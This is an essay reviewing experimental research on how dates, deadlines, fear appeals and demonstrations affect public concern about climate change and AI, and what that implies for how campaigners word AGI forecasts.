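In 2013, a team led by the University of Hawaii at Mānoa estimated "departure dates" for places around the world, the dates after which each place's climate would stay outside its historical range. Rickard, Yang and Schuldt (2016), in *Here and now, there and then*, tested how people respond to such dates.

The researchers wrote six mock news articles. All six described the same harms, but each set them in either New York City or Singapore and gave the departure date as 2020, 2047 or 2066. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* (Maiella, La Malva and colleagues, 2020) reports that 193 people in New York State and 183 in Singapore took part, with average ages of about 20 and 22. Each participant read one article, chosen at random, and answered 12 questions about climate policy on ten-point scales. The researchers also measured how risky participants thought climate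 change was and how they felt about it.

The articles made little difference overall. In University of Maine's *MPBN interviews Rickard about climate change communication study*, Rickard said that naming a city and a year "didn't have much of an effect" on perceived risk or policy support. The exception was US conservatives, who supported climate policy most after reading about New York in 2066, the nearest place and the latest date. (The review by Maiella and colleagues credits this result to liberals, but the original paper says conservatives.)

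Fear is one possible explanation. Rickard suggested in the University of Maine's *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions* that a date as near as 2020 might make people feel helpless. Her co-author Janet Yang said in the University at Buffalo's *Changing the message could help communicate dangers of climate change* (2016) that some dates might be "too close, too fear-inducing".

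Disbelief could explain the result equally well. The 2020 date came from tropical places such as Manokwari in Indonesia, and a conservative New Yorker might well have doubted that the local climate would change beyond recognition so soon. The 2066 date may also have matched what conservatives already expected. Većkalov and Rutjens found that conservatives see the effects of climate change as further off than liberals do, based on three studies of 654 people in the Netherlands and Britain.

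The result could also be due to chance. The study had 193 New Yorkers and six articles, so about 32 people read each article. If 30% of them were conservative, which is only a guess, each article had about ten conservative readers. Comparing two groups of ten gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, far larger than a short article usually produces. Yang said the study needed replication.

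The pattern resembles Menon and Zhang's result, in which only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. But that text raised worry across the whole sample without changing policy views, while the 2066 article seemed to affect policy support only among conservatives. Both results are consistent with people dismissing very near dates, but neither is strong enough to show that they do.

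### Whether conservatives respond better to later dates

*Discounting or Ideology?*, by Bolsen, Reifler and Shapiro, found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment. In November 2013, 801 Americans read that the climate was close to an irreversible tipping point. Some texts argued for taxing emissions, and others for cutting them to limit extreme weather. The texts called for action "immediately", "within 1 year" or "within 10 years", or gave no time limit.

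On average, the time limit did not affect support for an emissions cap or a larger federal climate budget, or people's willingness to cut their own emissions. But conservatives were more supportive when the time limit was longer. The estimates imply that changing "immediately" to "within 10 years" raised the most conservative respondents' support for a larger budget by almost half a point on a seven-point scale and lowered the most liberal respondents' by about 0.2 points. The pattern for the emissions cap was similar but not statistically significant.

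Wang and colleagues did not find this pattern in their study of Republicans. Each respondent judged five imaginary floods, which gave them 3,500 sets of answers, far more than Rickard and her colleagues had. Whether a flood was one year or one decade away generally made no difference.

However, Wang and colleagues told respondents how likely each flood was and asked them to imagine being in that situation. If near dates put conservatives off because they seem unbelievable, an experiment in which people are asked to take the date for granted would miss the effect. A decade is also much sooner than 2066.

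Stanley, Klas and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism*, found limited evidence that conservatives care more about the environment when messages compare the present with the past instead of the future. Their two large studies repeated a test from earlier research that had found this effect. In one of the two, the comparison with the past made liberals less certain about climate change.

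Results on timing are also mixed in studies that did not focus on conservatives. In an Australian experiment in *Climate Change From a Distance*, greater distance in time was associated with more environmentally friendly behavior. By contrast, Maiella and colleagues describe a study by Kim and Ahn in which students in the United States and South Korea saw an advertisement about the effects of climate change either next summer or at the end of the century. Those who felt that the effects were closer viewed using energy-saving light bulbs more favorably.

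This is too little evidence to justify giving conservatives later AGI dates. Bolsen and colleagues think their time limits had no overall effect because climate change is so politically divisive. AI regulation is less divisive, so conservatives might react to AGI dates much as everyone else does.

### "By 2050" or "in 25 years"

A message can say when something will happen by giving a date or the time left. Özlem Tetik and David Faro studied this choice through an analysis of climate news, eight online experiments and a field experiment. Faro summarizes the research in London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change*. In the news, 93% of headlines used dates, but threats consistently felt closer when the researchers gave the time left.

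Tetik and Faro (2025) report these results, among others, in *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*. "Felt time" runs from 1 (very short) to 7 (very long).

| Event | Date version | Time-left version | Outcome | Result with date | Result with time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon rainforest becomes savannah | by 2064 | in 41 years | Felt time | 2.46 | 2.17 |
| Andean bears face extinction | by 2063 | within 40 years | Felt time | 2.60 | 2.11 |
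| Andean bears keep a healthy population | by 2063 | within 40 years | Felt time | 4.31 | 4.23 (not significant) |
| Drought displaces 700 million people | by 2030 | in 7 years | Clicked on news alert | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Andean bears go extinct | by 2062 | as years left | Chose the bears' charity | 41% | 54% |

The researchers' explanation is that "in seven years" makes people feel that time is counting down. The effect seems to depend on people dreading the event, because the difference almost disappeared when the bears were safe. The effect reversed for good news in another experiment, in which 201 people imagined either paying or receiving $3,500 in October 2023, five months away. Of those who had to pay, 62% said that "in 5 months" felt sooner than the date, compared with 42% of those due to receive the money.

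None of these outcomes measures support for a law. The news alerts went to 23,035 people. Stating the time left increased clicks by about a quarter, but only by five or six clicks per thousand alerts. In the charity experiment, participants chose between a charity for bears and one for sea turtles, and the researchers donated $100 on behalf of one participant. The wording affected which animal people chose to help, but this choice doesn't show how much they were willing to give.

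*Is that the time?* (2026), King's College London's announcement of the study's publication in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, nevertheless describes the result as greater "support for action". Faro also suggests stating the time left to stress the need for quick legislation. This is plausible, but clicking on an article is much easier than accepting a new tax or regulation.

It may be harder to make a whole issue feel nearer than a single event. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, tried to make climate change feel closer in time and closer to people's own social groups, but the results were inconsistent. The arrival of AGI is a single event, like an extinction, but the harms that might follow, such as job losses and accidents, could be spread over many years. A message that makes AGI's arrival feel close may not make those harms feel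 close.

People may also need to know that others are acting before a feeling that a problem is close makes them more willing to act. In a Canadian experiment with 147 people, reviewed by Maiella and colleagues, Soliman and colleagues found that willingness to act increased only when participants both felt that a distant environmental problem was imminent and learned that acting was the social norm.

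### Deadlines for preventing harm

A departure date is when harm will come, whereas a deadline is how long people have to prevent it. The best-known climate deadline is "12 years left", which campaigners and journalists took from an October 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how it arose. The IPCC concluded that if warming continued at the same rate, it would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, which was 12 to 34 years after the report. News headlines presented the earliest of those years as the last chance to avoid catastrophe.

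Asayama and colleagues warn that a 2030 climate deadline can fail in two ways. The effects of climate change are more likely to be gradual or intermittent than sudden, so if 2030 passes without an obvious disaster, people may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm. Others may take the deadline literally and decide after 2030 that it is too late to act.

They also worry about how politicians would respond. People short of time tend to borrow it from the future, and a government could do this by letting temperatures exceed the limit for a while, or by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth without cutting emissions. Talk of an emergency could also help justify authoritarian rule. The warning might also appeal mainly to people already worried and alienate everyone else.

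Governments and companies could extend an AGI deadline even more easily, by changing the definition. If rules were due to take effect when AGI arrived, a company could choose a definition that its latest system did not meet and argue that the rules did not yet apply. Existing definitions range from having the abilities of an educated adult to generating $100 billion in profits.

Some climate deadlines have already passed. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) discusses "Three years to safeguard our climate", a 2017 *Nature* essay by prominent figures in climate policy. They warned that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Anyone who had repeated that warning had to explain in 2021 why the goals were still worth pursuing.

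But expired deadlines do not seem to have made new ones useless. In *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, Wagner and Samaras describe the 12-year deadline as the latest in 20 years of warnings that time was running out. They call it "both entirely wrong, and oh so right". Young people around the world still adopted it as a slogan, though nobody knows how many other people had stopped listening to such warnings by then.

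Asayama and colleagues concede that the deadline sparked calls for urgent action, citing the school strikes, the protest group Extinction Rebellion, the Green New Deal proposal in the United States and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. They also cite research that people concentrate on the task at hand when time is short. This is the best argument for deadlines, since campaigners need supporters to turn up and need legislators to put one bill ahead of others. But the same research leads Asayama and colleagues to worry that people who concentrate on a deadline may neglect whether a policy is fair or sustainable.

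At least one experiment, with more than 1,000 participants, has tested the "12 years" message directly. University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* reports that, compared with a control group, people who read a news article with the deadline saw climate change as a greater threat, were more supportive of the government making it a priority, and had more faith that they and others could do something about it. An article disputing the deadline did not raise support for political action.

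This is good evidence that a deadline more than a decade away doesn't immediately make most readers give up. It doesn't test Asayama and colleagues' main fear, which is about what people think once the deadline has passed. Testing that would require questioning the same people before and after the deadline. The evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline's nearness, because the researchers did not compare 12 years with, say, 30.

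### One AGI forecast in three versions

Suppose a forecaster expects AGI by the end of 2030. In December 2026, a campaigner could present that forecast in any of these ways:

- "AI will match human experts at almost all intellectual work by the end of 2030."
- "AI will match human experts at almost all intellectual work within four years."
- "Governments have four years to pass safety rules before AI matches human experts."

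The version with the date is closest to what Menon and Zhang's participants read, and Tetik and Faro's results suggest that it would make AGI feel further away than "within four years" would. Its main advantage is that a reader in 2028 will still know which year the forecaster meant, while "within four years" will by then be misleading.

If the climate results carry over, the phrase "within four years" should make AGI feel closer to people who dread it, by roughly 0.2 to 0.35 standard deviations. But it may make AGI feel further away to people who look forward to it, as it did for people who were due to receive money. Suppose that 60% of an audience dreads AGI, 40% welcomes it, and the phrase shifts the two groups by 0.3 standard deviations in opposite directions. On average, AGI would then feel closer by only 0.06 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4).

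Even among people who dread AGI, the effect on policy support could be small. In the As-If Machine experiments, each standard deviation of added closeness changed attitudes to science funding by about 0.13 standard deviations and attitudes to satellites by about 0.74. At those rates, adding 0.3 standard deviations of closeness would raise support for AI rules by between 0.04 and 0.22 standard deviations, or about 2 to 11 percentage points on an evenly split question. The true effect is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because participants in those experiments spent several minutes imagining how a problem would affect their own lives, while a campaigner's sentence only changes how a date is written.

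The version about governments is a deadline. The "12 years" experiment gives some reason to expect a deadline to work better than a bare forecast, because it implies that rules could still make a difference. But the deadline also goes further than the forecast. If AGI arrives in 2030, rules passed in 2031 might still be useful, and rules passed in 2029 might already be too late. A campaigner who turns the forecast into a deadline makes the same leap as the headline writers who turned the IPCC's range into "12 years left".

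All three versions will look wrong if 2030 ends without AGI, even if the campaign caused the delay. Rules that slow AI development would delay AGI, just as cutting emissions delays the date the world reaches 1.5°C. The AI Futures Project partly avoided this problem by making its forecast for 2027 conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. Campaigners could add the same condition, although listeners may remember only the year.

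## Whether warnings about AI change concern and policy support

In experiments, warnings about AI that give no date usually make people more concerned. Some also raise support for regulation, but by much less. Letting people see what AI can do has less predictable effects. Watching AI do their own job seems to make workers want restrictions on it, but Britons who used ChatGPT for a few work tasks became less supportive of government limits.

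### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, harms it already causes, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if for the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent.

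The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also included a scale from 1 to 10, on which the average rose by 0.31 points. That increase is about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

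Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Some critics argue that it does, and that this suits technology companies. In the second experiment, headlines about catastrophe lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a drop that just missed significance after the correction. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

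Participants also still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so within ten years. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said people were "much more worried" about present risks. That goes slightly further than the three main questions, which covered AI's capability, the likelihood of harm and its impact, but not how worried people were. Participants rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, which is odd if they took the catastrophes literally, since human extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring system.

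The ten-year limit also matters, because someone who expects AGI in 15 years could be terrified of it and still think a catastrophe unlikely within ten. A message that shortened this person's timeline might greatly raise their estimate, but Hoes and Gilardi did not vary how soon the danger was said to arrive.

Choi (2023) varied whether AI's effects were described as coming in the near or the more distant future. People saw greater risks when the effects were near, but not greater benefits. This supports the third premise, that a feeling of closeness raises concern, and suggests that nearness may make dangers, but not hopes, more prominent. It seems to conflict with Menon and Zhang's experiment, in which earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss. The results may differ because "the near future" is easier to believe than "2026".

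It is less clear whether headlines about catastrophe raise support for regulation. In their second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI policies and measured support for a petition for responsible AI development. But the main text of their article covers only how people judged the risks, and they left the policy questions out of the third experiment. Their results are therefore good evidence that such headlines can change what people think AI is capable of, but little evidence about whether those people then want new laws.

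### From concern to support for regulation

Another experiment from May 2024 allows a direct comparison of concern and policy support. Researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 US adults to read a mock news article about AI's benefits, one about its risks, or only a one-sentence definition of AI. Each article was just over 400 words and covered the same topics, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. For example, the benefits article described personalized teaching, while the risks article warned that students might no longer learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

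Participants answered on seven-point scales. The table shows how much each article changed the average answer, compared with people who read only the definition.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have positive effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
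| Importance of federal regulation | no significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI | no significant change | +0.31 |

(The published figures for the balance of benefits and risks and for support for development are identical, which may be a copying error.)

The risks article changed people's opinion of AI three to four times as much as their opinion of regulation. If it affected views on regulation only by making AI's risks seem larger relative to its benefits, each point of that change would have raised support for regulation by about 0.3 points (0.21 ÷ 0.67). This is a rare experimental clue to how strongly concern and policy support are linked, although the article may also have affected views on regulation in other ways.

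A ceiling effect could explain some of the gap, since most Americans already wanted AI regulated. Distrust of government could also explain some of it, because a reader who decides that AI does more harm than good may doubt that Congress can fix the problem.

The benefits article made people more enthusiastic about AI without making regulation seem less important, so campaigners may not need to frighten optimists before asking them to support rules. The risks article also reduced faith in science by 0.22 points, almost exactly as much as it raised support for regulation. The survey question was about whether science solves problems or creates new ones, so the change does not show that readers trusted individual scientists less. Still, campaigners who rely on scientists' warnings have some reason to be careful.

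These effects may be larger than a campaign could achieve. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which may be why the control group had 1,330 people and the article groups had only 829 and 877. This removed impatient people from the article groups but not from the control group, so the groups may no longer have been entirely alike. Also, many people who see a campaign's message will not read 400 words of it.

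Shorter warnings seem to have less effect. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) showed some people images and a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of these people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who received no message.

Warnings about jobs have also had limited effects on views about regulation. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people read news about technology's impact on either routine or white-collar jobs. The researchers expected the news to raise support for regulating AI, especially among people whose own type of job was in the story, but the average response was modest. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, even an optimistic political statement about AI slightly raised support for regulation, so warnings may work partly by getting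 people to think about AI as a political issue.

### Stories about one person

The content of a warning can matter as much as its length. Another study tested short stories about facial recognition errors, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each story had two versions: one followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics on how many people the problem affected.

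Participants reported their concern about AI before and after reading. Concern rose after every story, but significantly more after those about a single victim. The participants also found those stories more vivid, and this difference statistically explained the extra concern. (Vividness was something participants reported, so it could be standing in for another quality of the stories, such as sadness.)

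This is a problem for people who warn about extinction, because extinction has no victims yet and matters because it would kill so many people. But the most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. A hypothetical harm can therefore still be vivid, at least when it happens to a particular person.

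The result fits the study of Republicans and imaginary floods, in which the victims mattered but the timing generally did not. However, the result is only about raising concern. In the experiment with the risks article, most of the added concern did not turn into support for regulation, and there is no particular reason to expect a sad story to do better. Such a story may even lead people to want help for the victim or a ban on one product, rather than the limits on the most advanced systems that the campaigner wants.

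### Showing people what AI can do

Forecasts describe AI abilities that people can't see. If disbelief is the main obstacle, showing people what AI can do should work better. The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of AI doing their own core tasks. The videos affected support for restricting AI but not support for redistribution. Battiston and colleagues, who describe the result, imply that support for restrictions rose but do not say by how much.

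Menon and Zhang's forecasts, by contrast, left policy preferences "essentially unchanged", according to UC Merced. The videos may have had more effect because they were demonstrations rather than forecasts, because they were about each worker's own job, or because Anelli and colleagues asked about AI regulation while Menon and Zhang asked mostly about help for workers. Neither the demonstration nor the forecasts changed views on redistribution, the topic on which the two experiments overlap most.

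The video format itself is probably not the reason. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compares ways of presenting a scenario in international relations experiments. An AI-generated video changed policy preferences no more than a long plain text did, and did marginally worse than text with images.

Making the information personal may matter more than giving a demonstration. Golin and Rauh gave no demonstration and told workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs. This changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted and made them more likely to say they would join a union, but it did not make them plan to retrain. The effects came mostly from workers who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. A message about AGI can probably also alarm only people who expected something better.

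Information can have large effects when people can act on it themselves. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed videos to 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. A video summarizing evidence that AI displaces workers reduced managers' plans to adopt AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, several times the effect of most messages on policy attitudes. But managers can decide not to buy a product, whereas voters who want AI regulated have to rely on a legislature.

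### When people use AI themselves

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave people direct experience of AI. In July 2023, 1,041 working-age adults in Britain did three common work tasks. They improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged about half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

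Those who used ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. They were also more likely to expect AI to benefit people like them, and no more likely to fear losing their jobs. Yet they became more supportive of government-funded training. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these users expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about other people.

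This is nearly the reverse of what Anelli and colleagues found. Their demonstration changed support for restricting AI but not for redistribution, while using ChatGPT lowered support for restrictions and raised support for one form of help. The most likely explanation is that workers in the demonstration watched AI do their job, whereas those in the ChatGPT experiment used it as an assistant. The assistant may also have helped them earn money, because Haslberger and colleagues paid a bonus to the top 10% of performers in each group.

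The British participants all had ChatGPT accounts, so people with no interest in AI might have reacted differently, although 23% of participants said they never used their accounts. ChatGPT was also much weaker in 2023. Someone who gives a later system a whole project and gets it back finished may see it more as a replacement than as an assistant.

Still, the experiment helps explain why public concern stayed flat in Pew's polls while AI improved so much. With each new model, people see AI getting closer to human ability, but they also get something useful. Haslberger and colleagues assigned AI use at random, which the polls did not do, and this makes it much more plausible that everyday use offset some of the alarm caused by faster progress.

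Other experiments suggest that experience with AI often has no effect on policy views. In Manschein's (2023) master's thesis, *AI and the Future of Politics*, 199 people chatted freely with ChatGPT and another 226 watched a video explaining it. Neither the chat nor the video affected support for redistribution.

In a field experiment that began in February 2023, researchers hired more than 1,500 American online workers and told them that either an algorithm or a member of staff had decided which task they would get. Some workers got the task they wanted, which paid $3, and others got one that paid $1. Workers who were told that an algorithm had decided were less satisfied and put in less effort. But this did not change whether they wanted governments to use algorithms for decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps, even among those who did not get the better-paid task.

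Reading about AI changed the same workers' views, although experiencing it did not. Their job was to rate the tone of eight comments by experts, and the researchers randomly varied whether the comments were mostly favorable to AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion. Both favorable and critical comments moved opinion in the expected direction.

Showing people what AI can do therefore doesn't reliably raise support for restrictions when forecasts fail to. It seems to raise support when people see AI as a substitute for themselves, but it can reduce support when they see it as a tool. A campaigner who demonstrates an impressive AI system could easily make the audience want to buy it.

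### What goes wrong without a control group

Advocates sometimes report much larger effects than any of these. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 Americans read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. The texts covered experts' warnings, AI systems that take their goals too literally, an analogy in which an eight-year-old has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and a story about humanity gradually losing control. People spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. Afterward, 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that influencing public opinion about AI risk was "highly tractable".

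The pilot cannot support that conclusion, because everyone read a warning and there was no control group. The questions also made the study's purpose obvious by asking whether the reading had changed people's concern about AI and their views on regulating it. Someone who has just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and many people will give it to be polite. Of the 100 participants, 20 were Wilson's friends and family, whom Wilson thanked for putting up with months of talk about AI risks.

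The answer options also favored an increase. Three of the five were degrees of "more" (slightly, moderately and much) and only one was "less", so if participants had picked at random, 60% would have reported becoming more concerned. Wilson scored the answers from −1 for "less" to 3 for "much more", so random answers would have averaged 1.0. The actual averages were 1.5 for concern and 1.7 for support. People clearly did not answer at random, but the figures are less impressive when compared with what random answers would have produced.

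People are also poor judges of how much their views have changed. A participant who already wanted strict rules might choose "much more supportive" to express strong support. Since most Americans already support AI safety standards, many participants may have answered this way. Asking for their views before and after they read the text would have helped, but the second answer could still reflect a wish to please the researchers.

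Wilson also reports a "medium" effect on concern and a small-to-medium effect on support for regulation. These effect sizes compare the four texts with one another, so they don't measure how much reading any of them changed people's minds. Neither difference was statistically significant. The figure for support, 0.176, is about what chance alone would produce in a study of this size if all four texts worked equally well. The story about gradual loss of control did best on both questions, so it is worth testing again.

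Finally, nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Wilson asked both questions immediately after the reading. The experiment with online workers used a better method. Four to seven days after the workers rated the comments, a seemingly different employer invited them to a survey about their views. Nothing connected it to the earlier task, so they had little reason to try to please the researchers. Those who had read criticism of AI were still 8 percentage points less likely than those who had read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. The comments made little difference to support for using AI in decisions about parole and restraining orders.

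## Whether nearness makes people feel that nothing can be done

Most of the warnings in those experiments gave no date. PauseAI and climate researchers have both worried that a near date could backfire by convincing people that it is too late to act. Experiments with frightening messages have so far found little sign that such messages make people give up. Menon and Zhang's announced results do not cover whether readers of the 2026 text thought any policy could still work.

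### Fatalism, pessimism and resignation

Fatalism is the sense that an outcome will come whatever anyone does. It differs from pessimism, which is expecting harm, and from resignation, which is ceasing to try. A campaigner who thinks AI will probably kill everyone but still lobbies for a ban is a pessimist, not a fatalist. Someone can also be a fatalist without expecting harm, like an engineer who looks forward to AGI and thinks nobody can stop it. People who are neither may still resign themselves, for example because they are tired of campaigning.

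The effect of fatalism also depends on what people think can't be changed. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive whatever governments do may oppose a pause as pointless but still support safety tests, if they believe the tests would make AGI less dangerous.

### The argument from lack of time

Believing that AGI is near could make people fatalistic about regulation. Laws take years to draft, pass and enforce, so the sooner people expect AGI, the less they may think a new law can achieve. Weaker belief that regulation would work (response efficacy) could then reduce their support for it.

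The idea that nearness makes people feel that nothing can be done assumes that they think about how long it takes to pass laws, which many voters may never have done. It also assumes that a law is useless once AGI exists. That makes sense to someone who expects AGI to escape human control almost immediately, but others may expect governments to regulate AGI after it arrives, as they regulate cars and medicines.

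A lack of time also weakens some policies more than others. A government might need years to set up a new agency and hire its inspectors, but it could order a pause much faster, and the pause would create more time. A voter who comes to believe that AGI is two years away could reasonably lose interest in the agency and start to favor the pause.

People often support laws that they doubt will work, which weakens the last step, from doubting a law to opposing it. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* reports broad support for AI regulation among people who trust neither technology companies nor governments to implement it effectively on their own. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* describes a similar combination. Pew found 67% with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and Quinnipiac found 86% in favor of safety standards.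 If both figures are right for the whole public, at least 53% of Americans hold both views (67 + 86 − 100).

Doubt that regulation can work may still reduce support somewhat. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* reports that in the 2023 AIMS data, people who trusted the government more were more supportive of slowing AI down and banning some forms of it. But trust differs from response efficacy, since a person can trust the government's intentions and still expect it to act too late.

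Even if a near date makes a law seem less likely to work, it may also make the danger seem greater, which the argument from lack of time leaves out. Suppose a voter values a law by how much it would reduce her risk of harm from AGI. While AGI seems decades away, she sees a 10% chance that it will harm her without the law and a 40% chance that the law would prevent that harm, so she thinks the law would reduce her risk by four percentage points. When she comes to believe AGI is near, she halves the law's chance of working to 20%. If she also raises the chance of harm to 30%, because she now expects to be alive and working when AGI arrives, the law would reduce her risk by six points. If she raises it only to 15%, the law would reduce her risk by three.

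### When fear makes people turn away

Health researchers have long argued about whether frightening people makes them act. They call a message meant to frighten people into acting a fear appeal. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, an influential theory of why some fear appeals fail.

In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they are able to take it. If they think both are true, they try to control the danger by following the advice. If they see no effective action available, they try to control their fear instead. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* explains that they distance themselves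 from the risk emotionally or deny it. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who, instead of putting their phones away, persuade themselves that they can text safely.

Believing that AGI is near could make people see it as a greater threat without giving them any reason to think that regulation would work. In that case, the model predicts that people will avoid the issue.

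The model also implies that researchers could mistake this avoidance for skepticism. A man terrified by the idea of AGI in two years may comfort himself by deciding it is decades away. In a survey, he would give the same answer as someone who had calmly considered the forecast and found it unconvincing.

But support for the model is mixed. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which applies the model to fears about AI, reports that tests have not clearly proven it, although researchers agree that perceived threat and perceived ability to cope both affect persuasion.

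### What 127 articles on fear appeals found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. It compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a less frightening message or no message. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that attitudes, intentions or behavior moved in the direction the message recommended.

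| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| Message said the action would work or that people could take it | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message said neither | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommended a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
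| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

Fear appeals that included reassurance about efficacy had effects about twice as large as those that didn't, as Witte's model would suggest. But messages without it still worked on average, which contradicts the claim that fear backfires without a remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

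There is much less evidence on extreme fear. It comes from only 21 samples, so very frightening messages could plausibly work noticeably better or noticeably worse than moderately frightening ones. A warning that AGI may soon end humanity is surely a very frightening message.

The comparison of messages with and without reassurance is also weaker than a randomized test, because it is mostly between studies that may have differed in topic or audience. Some experiments did vary the reassurance directly. In one of the larger ones, by Wong and Cappella, the frightening message had no effect on intentions without strong reassurance (−0.01) and a large effect with it (0.81).

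Frightening messages also changed people's emotions far more than their views. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation but moved the outcomes by only 0.30 standard deviations. A frightening message about AI should therefore have only a weak effect on policy support, so a weak effect is not in itself a sign of fatalism.

Warnings about extinction might be less persuasive because they bring up death. Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk was the weakest of their themes in every demographic group, and they suggest that people avoid thinking about their own mortality. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages that used the word "death" had an average effect of 0.16 when measured the same day, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't. The difference was not clearly significant, and the messages about death still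 worked. Existential risk may also have done badly because people found it far-fetched.

Most of these studies were about health, where people can usually protect themselves, so the results may make fear look more useful than it would be for AI. Researchers also still disagree about the evidence. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a dispute that resumed after the 2015 analysis, when Kok and colleagues argued that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. A later review of 54 articles, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions toward vaccination.

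### Fear and hope about AI

A master's student at the University of Oxford tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI for a dissertation. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risk. All three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they got out of control. The fear article covered only these risks. The hope article emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

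The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a 7-point scale, 9% of people who read the fear article rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it as extremely low was a third of the control group's. However, readers found the fear article less credible, which offset some of its effect.

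Participants then said whether they would support a federal agency that regulated AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Each article's readers were significantly more supportive than the control group. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles were not significant. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.23 standard deviations, so one article may well have raised support more than another.

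The articles seem to have raised support in different ways. People who felt more fear were more supportive of the agency, whereas fatalism would have made them less supportive. The hope article frightened people less, but its readers had more faith that regulation would work and found the article more credible, which seems to explain at least part of its success. Believing that regulation would work therefore appears to matter for support of AI rules, as the argument from lack of time requires. But the fear article raised support too, so a frightening message about AI can be effective without offering hope.

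Support for a six-month pause on some AI development, however, rose most among people who read the fear article. People supported a pause more if they felt fearful and less if they felt hopeful, perhaps because those who think others are already dealing with the problem see less need to stop. Campaigners who add hope to a warning to prevent fatalism may therefore reduce support for a pause.

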